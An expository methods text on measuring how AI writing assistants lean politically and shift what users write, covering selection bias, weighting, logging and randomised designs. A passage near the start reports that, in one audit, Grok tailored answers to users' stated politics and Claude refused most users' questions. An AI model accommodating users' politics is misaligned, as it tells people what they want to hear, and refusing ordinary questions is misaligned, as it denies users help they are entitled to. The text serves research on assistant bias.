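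Ordinary use provides similar evidence. *@Grok Is This True?* analyses about 1.7 million requests for fact-checks on the social network X. The people who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of those who asked Perplexity. Pew Research Center's *Men are more likely than women to report using Gemini* (2026) reports that 11% of American men and 4% of women use Grok, while 44% of each use ChatGPT. Neither source concerns writing assistance, and people might choose a writing tool for more practical reasons, such as whether their employer pays for it.

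Sorting could mislead anyone comparing two assistants. Suppose the sceptical town uses the assistant whose suggestions are 70% favourable to the closure, and the supportive town uses a balanced assistant that offers equal numbers of sentences for and against it. The accepted text is 52% favourable for the first assistant and 68% for the balanced one, so ranking them by accepted text would put them in the wrong order.

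An assistant may also offer different text to different groups of users. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) sent six AI systems the same questions from scripted users who differed only in a randomly assigned political identity, which they revealed to the system. Grok accommodated conservatives and gave liberals centrist answers. Claude refused to answer most users but engaged more with conservatives, without accommodating them. If a writing assistant behaves like this, no single figure such as 70% describes its lean, which has to be stated separately for each kind of user.

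If developers train assistants on what users accept, they could also build the distortion into the assistant. Törnberg and colleagues tested a related process by training pairs of identical models on synthetic feedback based on opinion surveys. One copy in each pair received feedback that was 90% Democratic, and the other received feedback that was 90% Republican. Across three model families, the two copies then disagreed on 12% to 41% of unseen questions that sharply divided the parties. Random variation in training may account for some of this disagreement, but in every run the average difference matched the politics of the feedback.

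The 90% split was a deliberate stress test, and the feedback wasn't a record of accepted suggestions. In a smaller experiment, giving both copies feedback from the whole population cut the disagreement from 31.9% to 3.8%. Training on all users' acceptances together might therefore avoid most of the divergence between models, although the shared model would still learn from its users' most common views.

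### Weighting each suggestion by its acceptance rate

Researchers can reverse the distortion when they know the acceptance rates. Those who study recommender systems, which suggest films or songs, for example, have a standard method for this. People mostly rate films they expect to like, so the ratings a website collects are a biased sample of the ratings people would give if they watched every film.

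In *Recommendations as Treatments*, Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) show how badly this kind of selection can mislead. They filled in a complete set of ratings for 1,683 films and revealed 5% of it, making one-star ratings 64 times less likely to appear than four- or five-star ones. They then compared two sets of predictions with equal numbers of mistakes. One predicted five stars for films whose true rating was one, and the other predicted five stars for films whose true rating was four.

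The two sets of predictions had true average errors of 0.102 and 0.026 stars. One-star films were mostly missing from the revealed ratings, so the errors calculated from those ratings were 0.011 and 0.173, which made the worse predictions look better. Schnabel and colleagues recovered the true errors by weighting each revealed rating by the inverse of its chance of appearing.

The same method works for suggestions. If users accept a certain kind of suggestion 10% of the time, each accepted one represents ten that the assistant offered, so it gets a weight of 10. Let *x*ᵢ be 1 if accepted suggestion *i* favours the closure and 0 if it opposes it, and let *p*ᵢ be its acceptance rate. The estimated lean is

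*q̂* = Σ(*x*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ) / Σ(1/*p*ᵢ)

where both sums run over the accepted suggestions. For 1,000 suggestions in the supportive town, the calculation looks like this:

| Users and suggestions | Offered | Accepted | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters, favourable | 560 | 224 | 2.5 | 560 |
| Supporters, opposing | 240 | 24 | 10 | 240 |
| Opponents, favourable | 140 | 14 | 10 | 140 |
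| Opponents, opposing | 60 | 24 | 2.5 | 60 |

The weighted totals are 700 favourable and 300 opposing, which gives the correct 70%. Weighting also gives 700 and 300 in the sceptical town, where users accept 112 favourable and 102 opposing suggestions. *Going Beyond Popularity and Positivity Bias* (2024) explains why this works in general for ratings. If a rating appears with probability *p* and is counted 1/*p* times when it appears, it counts once on average.

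The correction makes the estimate less stable. In the supportive town, the 38 suggestions that users accepted against their own views make up 13% of the accepted text but account for 38% of the weight, so a few mislabelled sentences among them could noticeably change the result. If users accepted such suggestions only 1% of the time, each would have a weight of 100.

### Where weighting fails

Weighting can't recover suggestions that users never accept. Suppose 100 of the 700 favourable suggestions are so extreme that everyone rejects them. The other 600 still have a weighted total of 600, so the estimate is 600 out of 900, or 67%, and leaves out the extreme ones entirely. An analyst who knows that the assistant made 1,000 suggestions can tell that 100 are missing, but not what they contained.

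Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, analyse the equivalent problem in systems that choose what to show people. If a system never shows some options, its records don't show how people would have responded to them, and even unlimited data would leave the estimate biased. Their solutions include excluding those options and predicting the missing responses from the observed ones. For a writing assistant, the first would mean reporting a lean only for the kinds of suggestions users sometimes accept. The second would mean guessing the content of the most extreme suggestions from milder ones, which is unlikely to satisfy an auditor.

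Users who accept nothing, about a quarter of those in the social media experiment, cause the same problem, because accepted text doesn't show what the assistant offered them. This matters little if they saw the same mix of suggestions as everyone else, but an assistant that bases its suggestions on what users write may have offered them a different mix.

Correcting an estimate with acceptance rates from other users can make it less accurate than leaving it uncorrected. Suppose an analyst takes the supportive town's overall acceptance rates, 34% for favourable suggestions and 16% for opposing ones, and applies them to the accepted text from the sceptical town. Dividing by these rates turns the 112 favourable suggestions into 329 and the 102 opposing ones into 638. The estimated lean is then 34%, compared with 52% before the correction and a true value of 70%. Applying the sceptical town's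 rates to the supportive town raises its estimate from 83% to 91%.

Schnabel and colleagues found weighting more robust than this. In their tests, it never did worse than a simple average, even when they estimated the rates from very little data. But their data came from the population they were studying, whereas the analyst here has precise rates from a different population.

Real acceptance rates vary between groups. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, Indian participants accepted 10.1% of suggestions and Americans 4.8%. Such a difference biases the estimated lean only if the ratio between the rates for favourable and opposing suggestions also differs between the groups. If Americans were half as likely to accept every kind of suggestion, all the weights would be wrong by the same factor, which cancels out in the formula. The experiment can't show whether the ratio varied, because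 most of its suggestions were neutral.

Adjusting for the wrong characteristics also leaves the bias in place. The Facebook survey was weighted by age and gender, but not by education. After weighting, people with no more than a high-school education still made up only 21% of the sample, compared with 39% of American adults, and they were less likely to be vaccinated than graduates. Similarly, if young and old people in the supportive town held the same mix of views, weighting accepted suggestions by each age group's acceptance rate would leave the estimate at 83%.

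The best protection against all of these errors is a small random sample from the same users. To estimate how likely people were to rate each song on a music site, Schnabel and colleagues used about 2,700 ratings of randomly chosen songs alongside 300,000 that users had chosen to give. Weights based on these estimates reduced the average error of their rating predictions from 1.15 to 0.81 stars. *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* (2023) notes that such random samples are expensive and therefore small.

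Scoring 500 randomly chosen suggestions, including rejected ones, would estimate the 70% to within about 4 percentage points, so weighting would be unnecessary for measuring the assistant's overall lean. Weighting would be more useful for narrower questions, such as the assistant's lean on parking charges, where the random sample might contain only a few suggestions on the topic but the accepted text contains thousands. The analyst would then have to assume that users are as selective about parking as about everything else.

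## Recording offered, accepted and final text

Researchers can score a random sample of an assistant's suggestions only if someone kept them, including the ones users rejected. To separate Maria's contribution from the assistant's, they need a log of the suggestions she saw and what she did with them.

### What a log has to hold

Suppose Maria types "Closing the high street to cars would" and pauses. An invented log of the next 20 seconds might look like this:

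| Time | Event | Text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | Maria pauses | Closing the high street to cars would |
| 1.5 s | Suggestion 1 appears | make the town centre safer for families |
| 4.0 s | Maria presses Escape | |
| 5.5 s | Suggestion 2 appears | bring more visitors to the town centre |
| 7.5 s | Maria presses Tab | |
| 20.0 s | Maria finishes editing | bring fewer visitors to the shops |

A user's final letter says that closing the high street to cars would bring fewer visitors to the shops. A newspaper reader learns only that she opposes the plan, while the log shows that the assistant offered two arguments for the plan and that she rejected one and reversed the other.

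The log should include the text before the cursor because the assistant's suggestions depend on it, but the visible document may not match what the model received. In *From Use to Oversight* (2026), an experiment with a writing assistant, the software sends the model up to 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of recent text. In a long document, the model might never receive the paragraph in which the writer stated her position. Writers can also type instructions for the assistant in a separate box. The log should therefore keep the model's exact input, including any hidden instructions from the developer.

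Time on screen matters because a suggestion can disappear before the writer reads it. In the social media experiment, Jakesch and colleagues revealed suggestions letter by letter, so a writer who quickly resumed typing might have seen "make the town centre" but not "safer for families". An analyst who scored the whole suggestion would count an argument that the writer never saw. A very short time on screen makes it unlikely that the writer read the suggestion, though a long time doesn't prove that they did.

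The log should also distinguish dismissed suggestions from ignored ones. *Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026), a study of people writing about gratitude, recorded whether participants accepted, dismissed or ignored each suggestion. Pressing Escape is a deliberate refusal, but a user who keeps typing may not have looked at the suggestion.

An analyst who doesn't know the model's version could mistake a change in the assistant for a change in its users. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 66,000 suggestions that 113 programmers at a technology company received over six months. The company kept the model's version confidential, so the researchers used the editing software's version as a stand-in. Accepted suggestions tended to come from older software versions, possibly because the model became less useful as the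 programmers' code changed.

Some assistants also generate suggestions that they never show. The company that Jiang and colleagues studied uses a filter that predicts whether a programmer will accept a suggestion, and the researchers built a more accurate one. Such a filter lets users' preferences influence even the offered text. Suppose a model generates 70 suggestions favouring the closure and 30 opposing it, and the filter hides 50 of the favourable ones because opponents of the closure usually reject them. Those users see 20 favourable suggestions and 30 opposing ones, so the offered text is 40% favourable. That figure is correct for the product they use, but 70% of the suggestions the model generated were favourable. Measuring both requires a log that includes the hidden suggestions.

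### What each comparison measures

In the sceptical town from the earlier example, users accept 112 favourable suggestions and 102 opposing ones out of 1,000. Suppose they then edit 11 of the favourable ones so that they oppose the closure. With a complete log and a control group, an analyst could make four measurements:

| Measurement | What it estimates | Favourable to the closure |
|---|---|---|
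| Offered text | The assistant's lean in these contexts | 70% |
| Accepted text compared with offered text | Users' selection | 52% against 70%, or −18 points |
| Accepted passages after editing compared with before | Users' editing | 47% against 52%, or −5 points |
| Final text compared with the control group's text | The total effect on the letters | 24% against 20%, or +4 points |

Selection and editing here both make the text less favourable to the closure than what the assistant offered, but the letters still end up more favourable than what people would have written alone. Because the total effect is measured from a different baseline, adding the three differences gives no meaningful result. Only the comparison with the control group would include any influence on sentences that users typed themselves.

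To measure editing, the analyst has to compare each accepted suggestion with whatever replaced it in the final text. Comparing all the accepted text with the entire final text would give 52% against 24%, but most of that gap comes from sentences users wrote themselves.

*CoAuthor* (Lee, Liang and Yang, 2022) shows selection in real data from GPT-3, though for vocabulary instead of opinions. The researchers measured how varied the model's wording was by dividing the number of different word pairs by the number of words. The score was 0.876 for the model's sentences in finished texts and 0.868 for everything it suggested, a small gap but several times the sampling error. Someone who read only the finished texts would have slightly overestimated the variety of GPT-3's wording.

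### Measuring how much users take

Maria saw two suggestions and accepted one, so her acceptance rate is 50%. *Supporting Without Taking Over* also reports a "resolved" rate, which divides the number of suggestions participants accepted by the number they accepted or rejected. If a writer sees 100 suggestions, accepts 20, rejects 50 and does neither with the other 30, the acceptance rate is 20% and the resolved rate is 29%.

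Calculating the reliance share takes more work, because editing obscures which text came from the assistant. Gao and colleagues used the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of characters that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other characters come between them. For simplicity, this example uses whole words instead of characters. Maria accepted "bring more visitors to the town centre" and changed it to "bring fewer visitors to the shops". The longest series of words in both is "bring visitors to the". Her finished sentence has 13 words, so the reliance share is 4/13, or 31%, even though none of the four shared words expresses a view about the closure.

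This method can also find matches by chance, especially when it compares individual characters. If Maria deleted "safer" and typed "fears", the letters *f*, *e* and *r* would appear in the same order in both words, and the calculation would attribute three of her five letters to the assistant. A log that tags each character with its source as it enters the document avoids this problem.

The modification rate shows how often users change what they accept:

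modification rate = accepted suggestions later changed / suggestions accepted

Gao and colleagues define the modification rate differently, as a share of all suggestions. But their baseline group has a modification rate of 11.4% and an acceptance rate of 8.7%. Writers can't modify more suggestions than they accept, so the two rates can't have the same denominator. They counted an accepted suggestion as modified if it didn't appear in the final essay, so a changed comma counts the same as a deleted sentence.

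Edit distance captures the size of a change. The usual version, the Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. In words, Maria's distance is 3, because she replaced "more" and "town" and deleted "centre". The distance can be misleading when people add a lot of new text. *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (2026) followed AI-written code for a median of about 50 minutes. The original suggestions had a median length of 97 characters, but the median distance to the final code was 329, so much of it must have been new code. To measure how much of each suggestion remained, the study therefore ignores insertions:

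share remaining = 1 − (deletions + substitutions) / length of the suggestion

For Maria's sentence, this gives 1 − 3/7, or 57%.

Gao and colleagues' baseline group had an acceptance rate of 8.7% but a reliance share of 36%. The writer of a 60-word essay would produce similar figures by accepting three seven-word suggestions out of 34 shown.

Lee and colleagues found the reverse: writers accepted suggestions at a rate of 72.3%, but the model wrote only 27.4% of the text. Writers pressed a key when they wanted help and then saw five suggestions. Since they normally chose only one, the 72.3% must be the share of requests that led to an accepted suggestion. Counting every suggestion shown would reduce it to about 14%. Lee and colleagues also told writers to collaborate with the system, which probably raised the rate. Comparing 8.7% with 72.3% would therefore reveal more about the interfaces than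 about how much the writers agreed with their assistants.

### Public logs of writing

Lee and colleagues' CoAuthor dataset contains 1,445 sessions in which 63 people wrote stories and argumentative essays with GPT-3. It records every keystroke, request and suggestion with a timestamp, and tags each insertion as the writer's or the system's. Anyone can download the data or replay sessions on the CoAuthor website.

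Because the tags identify the source of every insertion, later researchers could track what happened to the assistant's words after writers accepted them. Davalos and Zhang (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?*, replayed the sessions and found that writers deleted only 7.2% of the characters that came from the model, compared with 9.6% of those they typed themselves. The final texts kept nearly all of the accepted wording, which could mean that writers endorsed it or that they didn't check it.

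CoAuthor has no group that wrote without an assistant, so it can't show the assistant's total effect on the text. GPT-3's suggestions also reveal little about how current assistants lean. The CoAuthor software is still useful, and *From Use to Oversight* adapts it to insert spelling and grammar mistakes into a fixed proportion of suggestions, which makes it possible to test whether writers notice them.

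The platform behind the social media experiment supports all four comparisons. Its published code, *AI-CRP*, saves every user action and suggestion with a timestamp. Researchers can give each group's assistant different hidden instructions and turn suggestions off for a control group. Setup takes about half an hour. The resulting assistant may behave differently from a commercial product based on the same model.

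Jakesch and colleagues also published their data, and Bhat and colleagues used it years later to study topics in the same sessions. They kept 1,291 of the 1,506 sessions after removing damaged or incomplete records and those with unusual writing or pause times. This removed about 9% of the control group but 17% of the people with an assistant, perhaps because more can go wrong when software has to record suggestions as well as typing. If the missing people were unusually heavy users, for example, the remaining groups would no longer be comparable, despite the random assignment. An analyst can check for this by comparing the finished posts of everyone in each group, including people whose detailed logs are unusable.

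Detailed logs of ordinary writing can still fail to separate the writer's text from an assistant's. *ScholaWrite* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2026) followed graduate students as they wrote five computer science papers over four months. Its dataset contains 61,504 writing actions, each with the text before and after it and a label for its purpose, such as generating ideas or improving clarity. The dataset is good evidence of how people revise papers, but it has no field for an assistant's suggestions. If a student pasted in a paragraph from a chatbot, the record would show the new text but not where it came from.

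### Text that enters by another route

If a user dismisses a suggestion and then types the same words, an analyst who has the offered text can search for close matches in what the user typed next. Paraphrases are harder to detect.

She might also paste in a paragraph from a chatbot in another window. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) reuses the keystroke logs from Hazra and colleagues' experiment on editing abstracts. It excluded 22 of 891 sessions because participants seemed to have used AI. An analyst who missed such sessions would treat the chatbot's text as the participants' own.

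Pasted passages are usually longer than anything people type without stopping, so looking for sudden large additions is one way to find them. Davalos and Zhang found no public dataset of people pasting in whole AI texts and lightly editing them, so they simulated 400 such sessions. A rule that flagged any burst of more than 511 characters caught 97% of the simulated sessions and wrongly flagged 1.7% of the real ones.

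Even that error rate would produce many false flags if pasting is rare. If 25 of every 1,000 sessions contained a large paste, the rule would catch 24 of them and wrongly flag about 17 others. About two in five flags would therefore be wrong, perhaps because the writer had pasted in her own notes. The rule would also miss anyone who slowly retyped a chatbot's answer.

*NIRVANA* (2026), a dataset of students' essays, puts the chatbot and the text editor in the same environment. It records students' questions, the chatbot's replies, and every keystroke and paste, so an analyst can match a pasted passage to the reply it came from. It does not record what a student asks a different chatbot, for example on a phone.

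### Errors in scoring the text

A log records the words, but someone still has to decide which side they support. In the study by Jakesch and colleagues, when two or more people labelled the same sentence, they agreed 84.1% of the time (a score of 0.76 after correcting for chance agreement). This is good agreement, but not perfect. Analysts with millions of suggestions need a classifier to label them, and classifiers also make mistakes.

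Suppose a classifier mislabels 10% of favourable sentences as opposing and 10% of opposing sentences as favourable. In the sceptical town, it would label 66% of the offered text favourable instead of 70%, while its figure for accepted text would stay at about 52%. The apparent effect of users' selection would shrink from 18 points to 14. In general, if a share *e* of each side's sentences gets the wrong label, the difference in the favourable share between any two sets of text is multiplied by 1 − 2*e*. An analyst who knows *e* can correct for this by dividing the measured difference by 1 − 2*e*.

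Classifier errors are a bigger problem when they depend on who wrote the sentence. Suppose the classifier labels polite objections as support, and the assistant phrases objections more politely than people do. The final text would then look more favourable than the control group's, even if both contained the same number of objections. To check for this, the analyst could have people label random samples of the assistant's sentences and of sentences written without it, then estimate the classifier's errors separately for each.

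### Logs from tools in everyday use

The most detailed recent logs from deployed assistants mainly concern programming. Jiang and colleagues analysed data that include the code before each suggestion, the suggestion itself, whether the programmer accepted it, and any changes made before the next suggestion. An analyst studying writing would want nearly the same records, plus the model's version. But the data are proprietary. *Evolving with AI* (2026), another study of programmers' logs, likewise provides only summaries because of a confidentiality agreement with its industry partner.

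Public records of coding agents, which carry out whole tasks, are easier to obtain. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) contains 635,886 sessions collected from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Each session records the agent's steps and links to any resulting pull request, a proposed change that a project can accept or decline. The dataset includes failed runs as well as successful ones. *SWE-chat* (2026) covers fewer projects but records whether a person or an agent wrote each line. The developers in the *SWE-chat* dataset chose to share their sessions, and they may use agents differently from developers who wouldn't.

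We can learn little about how writers treat AI suggestions from how programmers treat them. Davalos and Zhang found that only 13.7% of accepted code suggestions survived intact, while 92.8% of the characters writers accepted from GPT-3 reached the final text. The two measures aren't equivalent, since changing one character means a suggestion is no longer intact. But programmers can also run code and see it fail, and Maria has no comparable test when she accepts a weak argument.

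Privacy concerns make companies reluctant to collect the necessary text, let alone publish it. A complete log of Maria's letter would include everything she deleted, such as an angry sentence about a councillor. A research assistant screened Jakesch and colleagues' data and removed potentially sensitive records, but this would be difficult with millions of users. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) describes a commercial coding tool that sends usage statistics to its developers, who collect the surrounding code only from internal users because of the risk of leaks.

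*Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) describes a log that stores details such as the length of each suggestion, how long the programmer took to decide, and whether they accepted it, but no code or prompts. A similar log for a writing assistant would give an accurate acceptance rate but no estimate of the assistant's lean, because without the text nobody could tell which side a suggestion supported.

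A company could instead run a classifier on the user's own device to score each suggestion's stance, and send back only the score and the user's response. This would be enough to measure the assistant's lean and how users select among its suggestions, without collecting anyone's letters. Researchers would still need the original text from at least some consenting users to find the classifier's mistakes.

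## Randomised comparisons, and the error of sorting users by how much they accepted

Even a complete log can't show what a user would have written without the assistant. Researchers can estimate this with a control group, but they undermine the comparison if they then sort the people who had the assistant by how much they used it.

### Heavy users and the control group

Abdulhai and colleagues made this error in the experiment they ran alongside their study of essay revisions. They asked 100 people in the United States to write about whether money leads to happiness. Forty-five wrote without a language model, and 55 had the option of consulting one in a chat window. The researchers divided the 55 into heavy users, who relied on the model to write much of the essay, and light users, who ignored it or asked only for information or advice. Another model classified each essay as for, against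 or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among the heavy users than among the people who wrote without a model.

The experiment randomly assigned access to the model, but participants chose how much to use it. Someone with no firm opinion about money has more reason to ask for a draft, and would also be more likely to write a neutral essay without the model.

Suppose half of all people would become heavy users if they had a model. Without one, 40% of them would write a neutral essay, compared with 20% of everyone else. The control group contains both kinds of people, so 30% of its essays are neutral. If the model has no effect on anyone's essay, 40% of the heavy users' essays are still neutral. Comparing the heavy users with the control group would suggest that the model had made neutral essays a third more common.

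The size of the error is

error = share of light users × (*h* − *l*)

where *h* and *l* are the shares of future heavy and light users who would write neutral essays without the model. Here it is 0.5 × 20, or 10 percentage points.

Abdulhai and colleagues sorted people by their chat transcripts, their own estimates of how much they had used the model, and their final essays. If a bland, noncommittal essay looked like a model's work, its writer may have been more likely to count as a heavy user, and the outcome would then have helped determine the group. Sorting people before analysing the results prevented the researchers from choosing the split that gave the largest effect, but it didn't make the heavy users comparable to the control group.

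Their reason for the split was understandable. Many people with access to the model chose not to use it, and their essays show little about what happens when someone writes with a model, so including them dilutes any effect. The experiment was also too small to detect a diluted effect reliably. If the model raised the neutral share from 30% to 40% across everyone with access, detecting the change would take about 350 people in each group.

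*How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2018) warns that researchers often distort their own experiments when they split people by a post-treatment variable, adjust for one in a statistical model, or drop participants because of one. *Causal Inference* (2017), a review of the field, traces the warning about adjustment to a 1957 paper.

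### What the light users can reveal

An intention-to-treat comparison would compare all 55 people who had the model with the 45 who didn't. The 68.9% figure limits the possible results but doesn't determine them, because the calculation also requires the share of neutral essays among the light users. The statistical test behind the figure has 69 degrees of freedom, which implies that it compared 71 people, so there were probably 26 heavy users and 29 light ones.

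If the light users wrote neutral essays exactly as often as the control group, the share of neutral essays among all 55 users would be about 33% higher than in the control group (68.9% × 26/55). If the model had no effect on anyone, the two groups' overall shares should match, apart from chance, so the light users would have to write neutral essays about 62% less often than the control group to offset the heavy users. The light users' actual rate is the most useful clue to how much of the 68.9% comes from selection.

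Abdulhai and colleagues found that the light users' essays resembled the control group's in overall content, as measured by embeddings. This is some evidence that the model changed the heavy users' essays, since selection alone should have made the light users' essays unusual too. But embeddings also reflect style, so the labels for neutral essays would be a better test.

The researchers interpret the resemblance as evidence that people can consult a model for information without distorting their writing. That may be true, but the light users also selected themselves. In the invented example, 20% of them would write neutral essays without the model. If consulting it raised this to 30%, they would match the control group, and the comparison would miss a real effect of 10 percentage points.

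Selection probably matters less for the finding that heavy users felt their essays were less in their own voice than the control group did. Most people who write an essay alone would presumably recognise their own voice in it, whatever they think about money, so the model is a more convincing explanation for this difference than for the difference in neutrality.

### Dividing by the share who accepted

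An intention-to-treat comparison keeps the groups comparable, but it averages the effect across people who accepted many suggestions and people who accepted none. Analysts who want the effect on accepters alone often divide the overall effect by the share of people who accepted. *Identification of Causal Effects Using Instrumental Variables* (Angrist, Imbens and Rubin, 1996) sets out the assumptions that justify this.

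In the social media experiment, each of Jakesch and colleagues' assistants moved posts by 0.29 on a scale from −1 to 1, and about three-quarters of users accepted at least some suggested text. The calculation is

effect among accepters = 0.29 / 0.75 = 0.39

The original estimate had a 95% confidence interval of 0.25 to 0.33, which becomes 0.33 to 0.44.

The overall effect is a weighted average of the effect on accepters, *a*, and the effect on everyone else, *n*:

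0.29 = 0.75*a* + 0.25*n*

Dividing by 0.75 gives *a* only if *n* is zero. Statisticians call this assumption the exclusion restriction. Here it means that access to the assistant can change a post only if the writer accepts a suggestion.

The evidence on exposure contradicts the assumption that suggestions affect only people who accept them. Suggestions seem to influence the topics people choose for sentences they type themselves, and Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that attitudes shifted in groups that included people who had accepted nothing. If the suggestions moved non-accepters' posts by 0.15, the effect among accepters would be 0.34 instead of 0.39. If unwelcome suggestions pushed non-accepters' posts 0.10 in the opposite direction, the effect among accepters would be 0.42, so 0.39 is not a reliable upper limit.

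The assumption that the assistant affects only accepters fails if an accepter is defined as someone who took more than 75% of their post from the assistant. One in ten users did so. Dividing 0.29 by 0.1 would give an effect of 2.9 on those users, but no post can move by more than 2 on this scale, so people who accepted less must have been affected too. Defining an accepter as anyone who took at least one word avoids an impossible answer, but it treats someone who accepted one word like someone who accepted a whole post.

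The better figure for how an assistant changes what people publish is 0.29, because it needs no assumption about rejected suggestions and already includes any effect they had.

### Sorting people by what they would do

Analysts can validly compare accepters with the members of the control group who *would have accepted* suggestions if offered them. Frangakis and Rubin proposed this in 2002. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that every participant has two potential values of a post-treatment variable, one with the treatment and one without it. Analysts see only one value for each person, but the treatment can't change the pair, so they can treat the pair like age or any other characteristic from before the experiment. People with the same pair form a *principal stratum*.

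In an experiment with one assistant and a control group, nobody in the control group can accept suggestions, so there are only two strata, people who would accept suggestions if they had the assistant and people who wouldn't. Random assignment puts similar proportions of each into both groups, but researchers can't tell which stratum each person in the control group belongs to.

With two opposing assistants there are four strata. In an experiment about closing the high street, they might look like this:

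| Would accept from the assistant for the closure | Would accept from the assistant against it | Who they might be |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | People in a hurry or with mixed views |
| Yes | No | Firm supporters |
| No | Yes | Firm opponents |
| No | No | People who prefer their own words |

Suppose an analyst compares people who accepted text from the first assistant with people who accepted text from the second. People from the first row appear in both groups, but supporters appear only in one and opponents only in the other. The analyst would find a large difference between the two groups' letters even if neither assistant had influenced anyone.

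Vaccine trials have the same difficulty. Comparing infected people who were vaccinated with infected people who weren't can mislead researchers about whether the vaccine makes the illness milder. *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015) points out that the people who would become infected without the vaccine are probably not the same as those who would become infected despite it. The second group might, for instance, have weaker immune systems. A fair comparison would include only people who would become infected either way, and nobody can identify them with certainty.

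Analysts can still calculate the range of effects that fits the data. About 47% of Abdulhai and colleagues' participants became heavy users when they had the model, so presumably a similar share of the control group would have too. At one extreme, those people wrote all of the control group's neutral essays, so their neutral share would be about 2.1 times the control group's average. The actual heavy users' share was only about 1.7 times that average, so the model would have made them *less* neutral. At the other extreme, those people wrote none of the control group's neutral essays, and the model caused every neutral essay among the heavy users. Neither extreme is plausible, but analysts can't narrow the range without further assumptions.

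One such assumption is that people's earlier answers reveal enough about who would accept the model's suggestions. *Principal stratification analysis using principal scores* (2016) develops a method based on this assumption. An analyst could find which answers predicted heavy use among people who had the model, then give more weight to members of the control group who answered similarly. This works only if heavy and light users who gave the same answers would have written similar essays without the model.

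Abdulhai and colleagues asked all participants beforehand about their confidence as writers and their use of language models, but not whether they thought money leads to happiness. They could therefore match heavy users to control participants with similar habits, but could not match them by opinion, which probably matters more for whether an essay is neutral.

### What each design isolates

Randomly assigning people to assistants with different leans, as Jakesch and colleagues did, isolates the effect of the lean without requiring researchers to guess who would have accepted suggestions. Both groups see suggestions, pause to read them and can save effort by accepting them, so those features can't explain the gap of about 0.58 between the two groups' posts. But the design can't separate the effect of accepting suggested text from the effect of seeing it. Without a control group, it also can't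 show whether having any assistant changes the writing, for example by making it more neutral.

Measuring opinions before the experiment lets researchers study different kinds of user, for example by comparing supporters who had the assistant with supporters who didn't. But the question may prime people, changing how they respond to the assistant. Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs*, analyse the trade-off between this risk and the bias that comes from asking afterwards. They also consider randomly choosing when to ask each participant.

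Asking the question weeks in advance, as Williams-Ceci and colleagues did, is probably the best option for most writing experiments, although Blackwell and colleagues cite evidence that some priming effects last for weeks. Putting it among unrelated questions should help, since people would have less reason to remember it.

Having each person write both with and without AI gets closer to measuring the effect on an individual. The study by Röttger and colleagues compares each writer's assisted paragraph with the same writer's unassisted one, so differences in confidence between writers can't produce the result. The main analysis selected cases by the writer's preference, a post-treatment variable, but the results held when the researchers restored the excluded cases.

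The writers always composed their own paragraph first, so the results may not apply to someone who starts with a blank page and an assistant.

In *Do We Write What AI Tells Us To?*, Saumure and Meyer also had people write a message first, then showed them a GPT-4 revision that was either more positive or more negative. They found that the revisions substantially influenced what people wrote. Testing revisions in both directions helps separate the effect of the AI's slant from changes people would make to any first draft.

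Researchers can also record a person's answer immediately before each AI suggestion. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) asked people whether groups of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad on average. After each answer, participants saw an AI's answer and could change their own. They switched 32.7% of the time when the AI disagreed and 0.3% of the time when it agreed. In a separate experiment where people weren't shown another answer, they switched about 4% of the time, so most of the switching after disagreement was a response to the AI.

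Asking people to answer before they see the AI's answer shows what they thought beforehand, but only their very first answer is free of the AI's influence. In one experiment, the AI was biased towards "more sad", and participants gradually adopted this bias in the answers they gave before seeing the AI's. They chose "more sad" 49.9% of the time before they had any contact with the AI, and 61.4% in the last block of trials with it. If Maria typed her own version of each sentence before seeing a suggestion, her tenth sentence might already reflect the previous nine suggestions. She would also save no effort by accepting a suggestion, which removes a common reason to accept.

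A second control group, given a neutral assistant, separates the effect of an assistant's lean from the effect of having an assistant at all. The neutral assistant could offer equal numbers of arguments for and against the closure, with the same model, interface and suggestion length as the assistant under study. This group can't replace the one that writes alone, because balanced suggestions may change people's letters too. Researchers would also have to check the logged suggestions for balance, since a model that follows the user's text may not stay balanced for long.

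### A combined protocol

To measure how Maria's assistant affects letters about the high street, researchers could survey people's opinions of the closure four weeks before they write, among questions on other subjects. They would then group people by opinion and, within each group, randomly assign a third to write alone, a third to use a balanced assistant and a third to use Maria's.

The software would keep full logs for everyone. It would also run Maria's assistant on the control group's letters, storing what the assistant would have suggested at each pause without showing it to the writer. No assistant has influenced those letters, so the stored suggestions measure the lean of Maria's assistant across the contexts that people create on their own. Raters would score the suggestions and the letters without knowing which group they came from.

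The main analysis would include everyone in the group to which chance assigned them, even if they accepted nothing or their log was damaged. With equal numbers of supporters and opponents, the average stance of the letters might be as follows, on a scale from −1 to 1:

| Prior opinion | No assistant | Balanced assistant | Maria's assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Opponents | −0.60 | −0.50 | −0.35 |
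| Everyone | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

In these invented results, the balanced assistant moves both sides 0.10 towards the middle. Maria's assistant leaves supporters 0.05 and opponents 0.15 more favourable to the closure than the balanced assistant does, and these differences are the effect of its lean. Without the balanced group, the researchers would see supporters become slightly less favourable with Maria's assistant and might think it argued against them.

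The sample has to be fairly large. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference *d* between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

*n* = 15.7 × (*σ*/*d*)²

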